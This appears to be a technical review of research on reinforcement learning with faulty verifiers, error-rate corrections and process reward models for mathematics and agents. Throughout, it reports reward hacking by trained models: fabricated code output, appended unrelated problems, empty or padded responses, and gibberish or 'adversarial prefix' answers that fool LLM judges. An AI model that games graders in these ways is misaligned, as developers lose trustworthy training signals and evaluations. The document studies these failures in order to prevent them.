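Whole-group errors are also unsuitable for comparing false positives with false negatives. Whether the verifier accepts every wrong response in a group or rejects every correct one, all the responses get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Plesner and colleagues show that swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged, apart from the effect of a separate penalty for bad formatting.

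Some models learn poorly when the reward contains random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although the index J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. They also report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). Part of that loss may come from the training setup, which omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far an update can move the policy. Restoring clipping raised the noisy run's accuracy by about 6 points in a short test.

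### Patterned errors

The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues compared random and patterned errors on the same task. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new questions at every step. The researchers then tested each model on 500 further questions:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
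|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
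| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions at the same sampling temperature. Random errors lowered OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points, but both models still improved greatly with training. Training with the verifier that accepted "python" left both models almost unable to add, even though its false-positive rate was very low at the start.

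Accepting any response that contained the word "Certainly" did less harm because the models could add the word to a sound solution. They learned to open with it and then mostly calculated correctly. Once every response contained the word, every response passed and learning stopped. Accepting approximate answers had a similar effect. The false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, and accuracy then levelled off. This matches the theoretical case in which J falls to zero while some responses are still wrong.

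When the model used the word "python", it also wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, it wrote plausible code and reported −33.054. The verifier rewarded this every time, so the model learned to do it instead of the step-by-step arithmetic that had been working.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity that they call conditional advantage. They take all responses that contain the trigger, calculate each one's advantage using the correct verdicts, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are usually better than the model's other attempts. The researchers tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, and four of them illustrate the pattern:

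| Trigger | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work, and accuracy reached a plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended heavily on how common the trigger was at the start. The model learned to solve the sums without "Let me verify", which was fairly rare. With "Reason step by", which was more common, the model ended up repeating the prompt, which contains that phrase, without answering the question.

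Whether a faulty verifier ruins training therefore depends on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier never rewarded it for doing so and the model learned normally. The same model did badly when the verifier accepted approximate answers, probably because it could already produce answers that were nearly right.

A lower error rate doesn't always help either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that could pass by accepting approximate answers on only one side of the correct value. Accuracy ended up lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the verifier consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

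Making the trigger less reliable does help. When "python" made a wrong answer pass only half the time, the model stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with clean rewards. A wrong answer containing the word then earned an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer always earned 1. When the word worked 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but recovered after about step 100.

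Occasionally using the correct verifier fixed the plateaus. One step in ten was mostly enough, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

False negatives that followed a pattern were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

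Wrong answer keys also produce patterned errors, but the policy can't exploit them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report an average drop across five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. These drops are larger than those in the random-error experiments where training was most tolerant, but far smaller than the "python" collapse.

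### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs may be able to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct.

Write FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong response earns an average of FPR. Subtracting FPR from every reward changes these averages to 1 − FPR − FNR and 0. Dividing by 1 − FPR − FNR then changes them to 1 and 0, the rewards that a perfect verifier would give. The "backward" correction is therefore

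corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of about +1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct responses average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong responses average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, and they become extreme when the verifier is poor. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, the corrected rewards are +6 and −4, which makes training unstable.

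The "forward" correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from an accepted response by FNR and the update from a rejected response by FNR − 1. In the first example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and they average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct responses gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

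However, GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the group mean by the same amount, and dividing every reward by a constant divides the standard deviation by that constant too, so the advantages don't change. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 responses, the accepted ones get an advantage of about +1.7 with or without the correction. The forward weights also differ from the raw rewards only by a constant, so normalisation would remove that difference too.

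Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and do not use the usual normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a group average.

These changes make it hard to tell what the correction itself contributes, because the main experiment doesn't include a run that makes them without correcting for the error rates. Under the paper's assumptions, uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average, because adding a constant to every reward has no average effect. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward version also changes how training treats groups whose responses all get the same reward. If the verifier rejects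 all 16 responses, the policy learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but the forward version makes all of them less likely.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics using rewards with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%. They reported that both corrections beat uncorrected training on average across six benchmarks and came close to training on clean rewards. Uncorrected training also damaged abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the corrected runs stayed at about 74%.

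In another experiment, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. Average accuracy on mathematics for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

Gupta and Joshi give 31.2% for the forward correction and 20.4% without correction, probably from another version of the paper. In either version, the uncorrected result is surprisingly poor, because J was at least 0.35 for every format and the theory therefore predicted a clear improvement. Something in the training setup besides the error rates may have worsened the uncorrected result. If so, the comparison overstates the gain from correction.

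The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. To estimate how often it rejected correct answers, Cai and colleagues sent about 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that judges whether an answer is right. They assumed that every answer the checker accepted was correct. Combining TinyV's judgments with the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, depending on the model. When each model had eight attempts per problem, two of the four did slightly worse than with the checker alone.

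Neither correction can distinguish an accepted error from a correct response, since both have an observed reward of 1. In the first example, a made-up answer containing "python" would get the same +1.29 as a sound calculation. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains whenever the verifier's errors depend on features that training can make more or less likely. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit. They report that the forward correction failed on the wrong answer keys used by Zhu and Kang, even when it used the true error rates.

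### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its results seem to suggest that the verifier's verdicts hardly matter. Gupta and Joshi, who cite the 2026 conference version, report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Qwen models also improved when they were rewarded for incorrect answers.

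The gains did not extend to other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Random rewards have a J of zero, so training on them should produce no improvement on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping in GRPO. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio passes a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2, updates that would move it further in that direction have no effect.

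Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 90%, the upper limit is 108%, which it can never reach, while the lower limit is 72%. Clipping therefore blocks some random decreases in the token's probability but no increases. If a token starts at 5%, the limits are 4% and 6%, and both can take effect. On average, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen2.5-Math they strengthened a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. If that habit leads to more correct answers, accuracy rises without any information from the verifier.

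Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations for the gains. One is that the model's training data included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that was not in the models' training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation attributes the gains to the model's existing strength. Its proponents calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open.

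Under any of these explanations, the result doesn't show that accepted errors are harmless. A random reward gives the policy no trigger to learn. It can strengthen an existing good habit, but Egashira and colleagues showed that rewarding a bad one can destroy a model's ability to do the task. Code-like reasoning, which appears in both studies, may have helped Qwen2.5-Math on competition problems, but it ruined a smaller Qwen model's arithmetic when the verifier rewarded any response that mentioned Python.

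Rewards for incorrect answers are also hard to interpret, because some of the answers may be right. Zhu and Kang collected answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

### How injected errors differ from real ones

Plesner and colleagues added new random errors to the reward each time a question came up, so a response that passed by mistake in one round might fail in the next. A real verifier often repeats its mistakes, and they say their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

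Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, which is consistent with reward hacking. The smaller judge also reduced the score much more than flipping 20% of whole groups did. But they trained only one model with each judge, and they did not identify how the model might have exploited the weaker judge.

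Experiments with patterned errors may be unrealistic in the other direction. Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers themselves and usually made them work every time. Real verifiers may have several weaknesses, some of which may be hard for a policy to find. The experiments show that a single reliable trigger can cause collapse, but they don't measure how often verifiers in actual use contain one.

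The design also needs a trustworthy verifier to start with, which limits it to tasks that are easy to check. Developers have most reason to worry about verifier errors in fields such as medicine or open-ended writing, where no such verifier exists. The models are fairly similar too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

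Another limitation for mathematical reasoning is that the trusted verifiers in these experiments checked only final answers, so a response in which two mistakes cancel out would count as correct even in the clean runs. Cai and colleagues give formulas for correcting rewards on individual steps, but their experiments reward only the final answer.

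## Experiments that reward every step with a learned checker

In the pencil solution with two cancelling errors, a step verifier could reject the first step, 12 × 15 = 170. It could also identify which part of a response went wrong, which checking only the final answer cannot do. In theory, checking a chain before it is finished can also catch an error before later steps build on it.

These are the main arguments for training on process reward models, which are learned step verifiers. But the method has a poor record. DeepSeek listed it among its unsuccessful attempts, and in most of the experiments below, the policy at some point learned to earn high scores without solving the problems.

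### How a process reward model is trained

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a typical learned checker. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. They trained it on PRM800K, the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The checker reads the question and the solution so far, and gives each step a score that is positive if the step looks correct and negative if it looks wrong.

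PRM800K took about 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. The majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single grading. Their best checker for training is a generative model that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a final yes or no for the whole solution.

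Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a checker without correctness labels. They measured how much probability a general-purpose language model gave to each possible position of the first error, considering about 13 solutions together. They then trained the checker to pick the positions to which the model gave the highest probability.

Researchers often compare checkers on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the checker must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Cheng's checker scored 57.5 and Rahman's best scored 67.5. The unsupervised checker averaged about 48. On the hardest problems, it located the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and passed 48% of sound ones.

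### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all the rewards that follow. In reasoning, a wrong step can therefore still receive high credit if the steps after it earn enough reward.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of them wrong. The checker gives every correct step 1, and it gives a wrong step 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so ρ is 0.2 for single steps. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a flawless solution gets 10 and the flawed one gets 9.2 on average, so the error lowers the expected reward by only 8%. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, the flawless solution gets 1 and the flawed one gets 0.2 on average, so the error lowers the expected reward by 80%.

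Summing the step scores also rewards length. If the policy adds two filler steps that restate the question, the flawed solution's expected reward rises to 11.2, more than the flawless solution's. Filler does not change the minimum score. By 2024, researchers had reported policies that increased their reward by repeating easy steps.

The minimum has the opposite weakness: it favours short responses, unless something else requires an answer, because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail. If the checker also rejects 2% of correct steps at random, a flawless ten-step solution passes 82% of the time, while a single correct step passes 98%.

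Cheng and colleagues proposed the minimum for training in a method they call PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Earlier steps share the blame because they led to the worst step. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation:

adjusted score = score × exp(−score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps)

The usual code then sums the adjusted scores. The paper's experiments use T = 0.1. At that setting, if a solution has two steps scored 0.9 and 0.5, the lower score gets 98% of the weight and the total is 0.51.

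One response from their training data shows the difference. It has three steps of planning followed by six of calculation, some of them wrong. With the sum, the planning steps get credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every calculation step gets a negative credit. Even a calculation step that the checker scored at about 0.9 gets a negative credit, because the low scores after it outweigh its own. Training on these credits encourages the policy to plan and then stop. With the minimum, all nine steps become less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

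### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. When they summed the step rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and verified answers did not prevent this. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below its 39.5% before training.

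The minimum worked much better. The results for the best saved version of the same model were:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Verified answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 48.3% |
| Step scores on all problems, verified answers on 10% | 53.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% with step scores only, but the five benchmark results it lists average 48.3%. Most of the five-point gain from adding verified answers comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the gain averages 0.6 points. The mixed reward also did best on the other two models, by 2 to 3 points.

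Policies trained on step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as policies trained on verified answers. This supports the argument for earlier feedback, at least while training is going well.

It did not remain healthy. Around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every experiment that used only step scores ended in reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of degenerate output:

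| Output | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that never calculate anything | The sum gives high credit to planning steps | Use the minimum |
| One enormous step | The baseline penalised responses with more steps | Calculate the baseline per token |
| Empty or irrelevant text, such as "Happy Birthday" | The checker scores a step without knowing whether anything follows | Add some verified answers |

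The last kind ended the runs that used the minimum. A polite opening contains no mathematical error, and a checker that processes steps from left to right can't detect that no solution will follow. Adding verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable, because a response without an answer gets no reward from an answer checker.

The mixture can also fail. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while training Qwen2.5-7B with some verified answers. Until step 361, the answer checker accepted no responses that were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. At that step it accepted some, and accuracy collapsed at step 365. The step checker did not catch the repetition either, since PRM800K contains no examples of it.

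The paper attributes the collapse to these accepted responses. It reports that giving them a reward of zero helped little, and that the policy had switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition measure missed. But rejected responses became longer and more repetitive at the same time, so the accepted ones may have been partly a symptom of a policy that was already breaking down.

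### Solved problems, extra steps and missing steps

Rahman and colleagues found other ways for a policy to exploit a checker. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The generative checker graded the steps before giving a final verdict, but they initially used only this verdict as the reward.

Without rules about format, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and two sets of AIME competition problems fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the question, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the correct answer was that a walk takes 204 minutes. The response gave 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the checker gave it full marks. Training with a version of the checker that gave a verdict without grading each reasoning step also collapsed, but only after about 400 training steps.

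A simple program solved this problem by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. With these rules in place, the policy trained on the generative checker's verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained on reference answers. That gain came from the verdict alone, so it isn't evidence for rewarding steps separately.

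The format rules did not stop the exploits that appeared when the authors put step marks into the reward. One design was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

If the checker marks one step wrong out of ten, the first term is 0.36. If the policy splits the other nine steps into nineteen, the term rises to 0.38. When every response in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences like this one. The policy's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at step 270. Both versions reached the correct answer, so the extra steps were padding. Of the four reward designs tested, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

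Another design changed a step's probability only when its mark agreed with the result for the whole response. For example, a step marked correct in a failed solution was neither encouraged nor discouraged. This design gave the highest accuracy, 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But in a version without a penalty on steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the checker marked few steps in long solutions as wrong.

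A third design led to shorter solutions. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then normalised these rewards across all steps in the group. Suppose a group has 16 correct solutions, 15 with ten steps each and one with a single step. Each step in the long solutions earns 0.1, and the single step earns 1. After normalisation, the single step has an advantage of about +12, while the first step of each long solution has about −0.8. Although this step-level part made up only 20% of the total advantage, the policy learned to pack whole solutions into one step.

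Rahman and colleagues say that growth in the second of these designs and shrinkage in the third occur "without step penalties". They don't define the penalties or report step counts with the penalties applied, so it is unclear how well the penalties work. There is much better evidence that format rules stopped appended problems.

### Checkers trained with and without human labels

Cheng and colleagues concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when training relies only on a process reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues found exceptions. They built two checkers from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. They used each to train three policies with PURE's minimum, and repeated each combination with three random seeds:

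| Policy | Checker trained on human labels | Unsupervised checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 steps | No hacking seen in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No hacking seen in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around step 30 | Hacking began around step 100 |

The policies trained with the supervised checker ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which earned a process reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised checker, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases and wrote both equations, but solved neither. The checker scored this response 0.99.

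In the runs where training did not fail, the results were good. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised checker, compared with 43.2% after training on verified answers. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was under 2 points.

To find out why the unsupervised checker was harder to exploit, Gadetsky and colleagues used its labels to train a third checker with the ordinary supervised method. With this checker, Qwen2.5-7B no longer collapsed into empty responses, but it wrote full solutions as one long step, leaving the checker only one step to score. The pattern of the labels therefore seems to matter more than the training method, but Gadetsky and colleagues have not established which feature of the labels prevents empty responses.

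The supervised checker failed much sooner here than in the original PURE experiments, where the policy lasted until about step 270. One possible reason is that Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues had used for step scores alone. The two supervised checkers also came from different base models. But training with the unsupervised checker used the same higher learning rate, so that rate doesn't explain the unsupervised checker's advantage.

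The studies disagree about verified answers too. Gadetsky and colleagues also added them for 10% of the problems, but this did not reliably delay hacking, and in one case hacking began earlier. A rough calculation shows why 10% may be too little. Suppose a full solution earns an average process reward of 0.5 and is right 70% of the time. Verified answers raise its average reward by 0.07, to 0.57, still less than the 0.65 for an empty response. The share of verified answers needed therefore depends on how highly the checker scores text with no content.

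### Fluent mathematics with wrong answers

In the cases so far, policies mostly exploited checkers by leaving work out, padding it or changing the subject. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a policy that exploited a checker by writing bad mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with two public process reward models whose scores mean different things.

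The Skywork checker estimates the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, and the reward was its score for the last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked mathematical but were wrong.

To see how much of the gain came from style, the authors had a language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics, using problems that were not in the training set. The average scores were:

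| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the policy after training | 0.641 |
| From the policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from better reasoning or from flawed arguments that the checker scores highly in any wording.

The second checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for wrong steps, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become the same single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in using the minimum score as the reward.

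The conditions in this study made hacking more likely, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, which left very few correct solutions to reinforce. The study shows that the Skywork checker can reward invalid mathematics, but a policy that already solves many of its training problems might be less prone to hacking.

### The same pattern in an agent

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a small Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The checker scored each action by predicting whether the agent would eventually succeed. Choudhury trained it on how often the agent had succeeded after each action over many plays of the games.

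With a checker trained on 10,000 recorded games, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several checkers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together.

Retraining the checker helped. Choudhury repeatedly collected new games from the latest agent, trained a new checker on them, and used it to train the next agent. Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. But the new checkers' training targets came from the game's record of success and failure. Without such a record, retraining would need another source of correct targets.

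### Invalid steps and missing work

Process reward models can fail by accepting invalid mathematics or by rewarding text that doesn't do the task. The studies provide much more evidence of the second:

| Study and reward | What earned high scores | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, sum | Plans without calculations | Missing work |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum | Empty or irrelevant text | Missing work |
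| Cheng and colleagues, doubled step scores | Long repetition | Off-task text |
| Rahman and colleagues, no format rules | Unrelated solved problems | Off-task text |
| Rahman and colleagues, share of correct steps | Needless but valid steps | Padding |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, human labels | Empty text | Missing work |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, no labels | One correct opening step | Missing work |
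| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork checker | Fluent but flawed solutions | Invalid mathematics |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen checker | One introductory sentence | Missing work |

Choudhury's agent fits neither description, because its checker predicted success and did not judge whether a step was valid.

The two failures need different remedies. Better error detection would lower ρ and help against flawed solutions, but it would not help when a model writes a correct opening step and then stops, since even a checker with a ρ of zero should pass that step. This second failure occurs because the reward depends only on whether the steps are free of errors. A developer can fix it by also requiring a complete answer to the right question, through verified answers, format rules or a rubric for the whole solution.

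This may be why ProcessBench is a poor guide to how a checker will perform in training. Rahman and colleagues' generative checker scored slightly lower on ProcessBench when it wrote explanations than when it gave only marks (65.7 against 67.5), but the version with explanations trained the better policy, with average accuracy of 47.4% against 44.1%. ProcessBench measures how well checkers find errors in genuine attempts at a problem, so it doesn't test how they score an empty solution.

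Missing work is also easier to notice than flawed work. When Gadetsky and colleagues' policies collapsed into empty text, response length dropped abruptly and the distance from the starting model jumped. A developer can see both changes without knowing any correct answers. Fluent but flawed solutions may not produce such a signal. In Choudhury's experiments, the agent's success rate fell, but the drop did not show up in any checker's scores.

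On this evidence, step scores help speed up training when something else confirms that the policy has finished the task. Whether they teach valid reasoning is still largely untested. In all three mathematics studies that reported accuracy gains, the gains were in correct final answers, and a solution with two errors that cancel out would also get full marks on those benchmarks.

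## Errors found in working verifiers, and what training makes of them

In the experiments with added errors, the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong because they had added the errors themselves. To find errors in a verifier that developers use, researchers need to check its verdicts against another source, which may be a person, a stronger model, a larger set of tests, or a rule that fixes the right verdict in advance. The measured false-positive rate depends on the choice of source, sometimes heavily.

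### What rule-based checkers miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 responses. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people checked 200 of these judgments and almost always agreed with them.

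By this standard, more than 99% of the answers that each rule-based checker accepted from a strong open model were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder datasets. For example, a rule-based checker may not recognise that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours. Such rejections were more common with responses from stronger models, partly because those models solve questions with more complicated answers.

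A language model can recognise many of the correct answers that the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, model-based verifiers raised recall, the share of correct answers accepted, from 84% to 92%. For training, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that applies the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a language model. Across the four datasets, the hybrid's recall was about 3 percentage points higher than the rules', and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

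Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The best saved version averaged 55.1% on six benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and 58.3% when trained with a hybrid that used a small DeepSeek model. A rule-based checker graded these benchmarks, and they thought this might put the hybrid at a disadvantage. But when GPT-4o graded them instead, the gap narrowed from 3.2 points to 2.0.

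### A better classifier that gave a worse training signal

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small DeepSeek model to judge answers, aiming for shorter and more focused judgments. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62%. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 68% to 73%.

Training with this verifier went well for about 450 iterations, and then the reward suddenly surged. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, and its verdicts showed no such improvement. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with a long stretch of gibberish. These answers are obviously wrong, so this finding depends much less on the choice of judge than the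 recall figures do.

The classification test could not reveal this weakness because, like ProcessBench, it used genuine attempts at the problems. A competent model doesn't answer with a lone bracket, so the verifier's score did not depend on how it treated such answers.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on several verifiers, using about 471 questions. The table shows how often three of the tricks worked. An "adversarial prefix" is a sentence asserting that the answer is correct.

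| Verifier | Precision / recall on ordinary answers | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Adversarial prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model, before fine-tuning | 68% / 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% / 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | 90% / 86% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79% / 62% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These figures confirm that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of resistance to tricks. But they don't fully explain why one run collapsed. Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model accepted empty symbols nearly as often as the verifier in that run, and gibberish about twice as often, yet the policy trained with it showed no sign of hacking. Chance may have decided which policy discovered a trick that worked.

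Hard questions are a likely place for a policy to discover a trick that fools the verifier. If the trick passes 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.3. An honest attempt averages 0.8 on a question the policy solves 80% of the time, but only 0.1 on one it solves 10% of the time.

The xVerify models resisted nearly all the tricks. They give a verdict directly, while the others first write out their reasoning, which Huang and colleagues suggest the tricks can disrupt. A policy might still find weaknesses in xVerify that the 13 tricks do not cover.

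### Errors by type of answer

The audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* needs no judge. It changed the meaning of some answers to find errors that verifiers accept, and reworded others without changing their meaning to find correct answers that verifiers reject. It used 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. The author still had to judge which formats each verifier claims to handle.

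The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, math-verify, disagreed on half the pairs. Most of the wrong rejections had trivial causes. With math-verify's default configuration, 93% of them involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. The figures depend on the mix of answers. Without the 2,000 answers that the author made up to cover rare formats, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two best verifiers swapped ranks.

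A policy can probably learn to leave out a full stop, much as the models in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues learned to avoid formats that the verifier rejected. Accepted errors are more worrying, and the audit found one with a sharp boundary. One verifier, a reference design that compares answers as text, then as numbers and then as algebra, allows a relative difference of 0.01% between numbers. The audit gave it answers that were off by one:

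| Correct answer | Answers tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0% |
| 10,000 or more | 206 | 100% |
| All | 1,287 | 16% |

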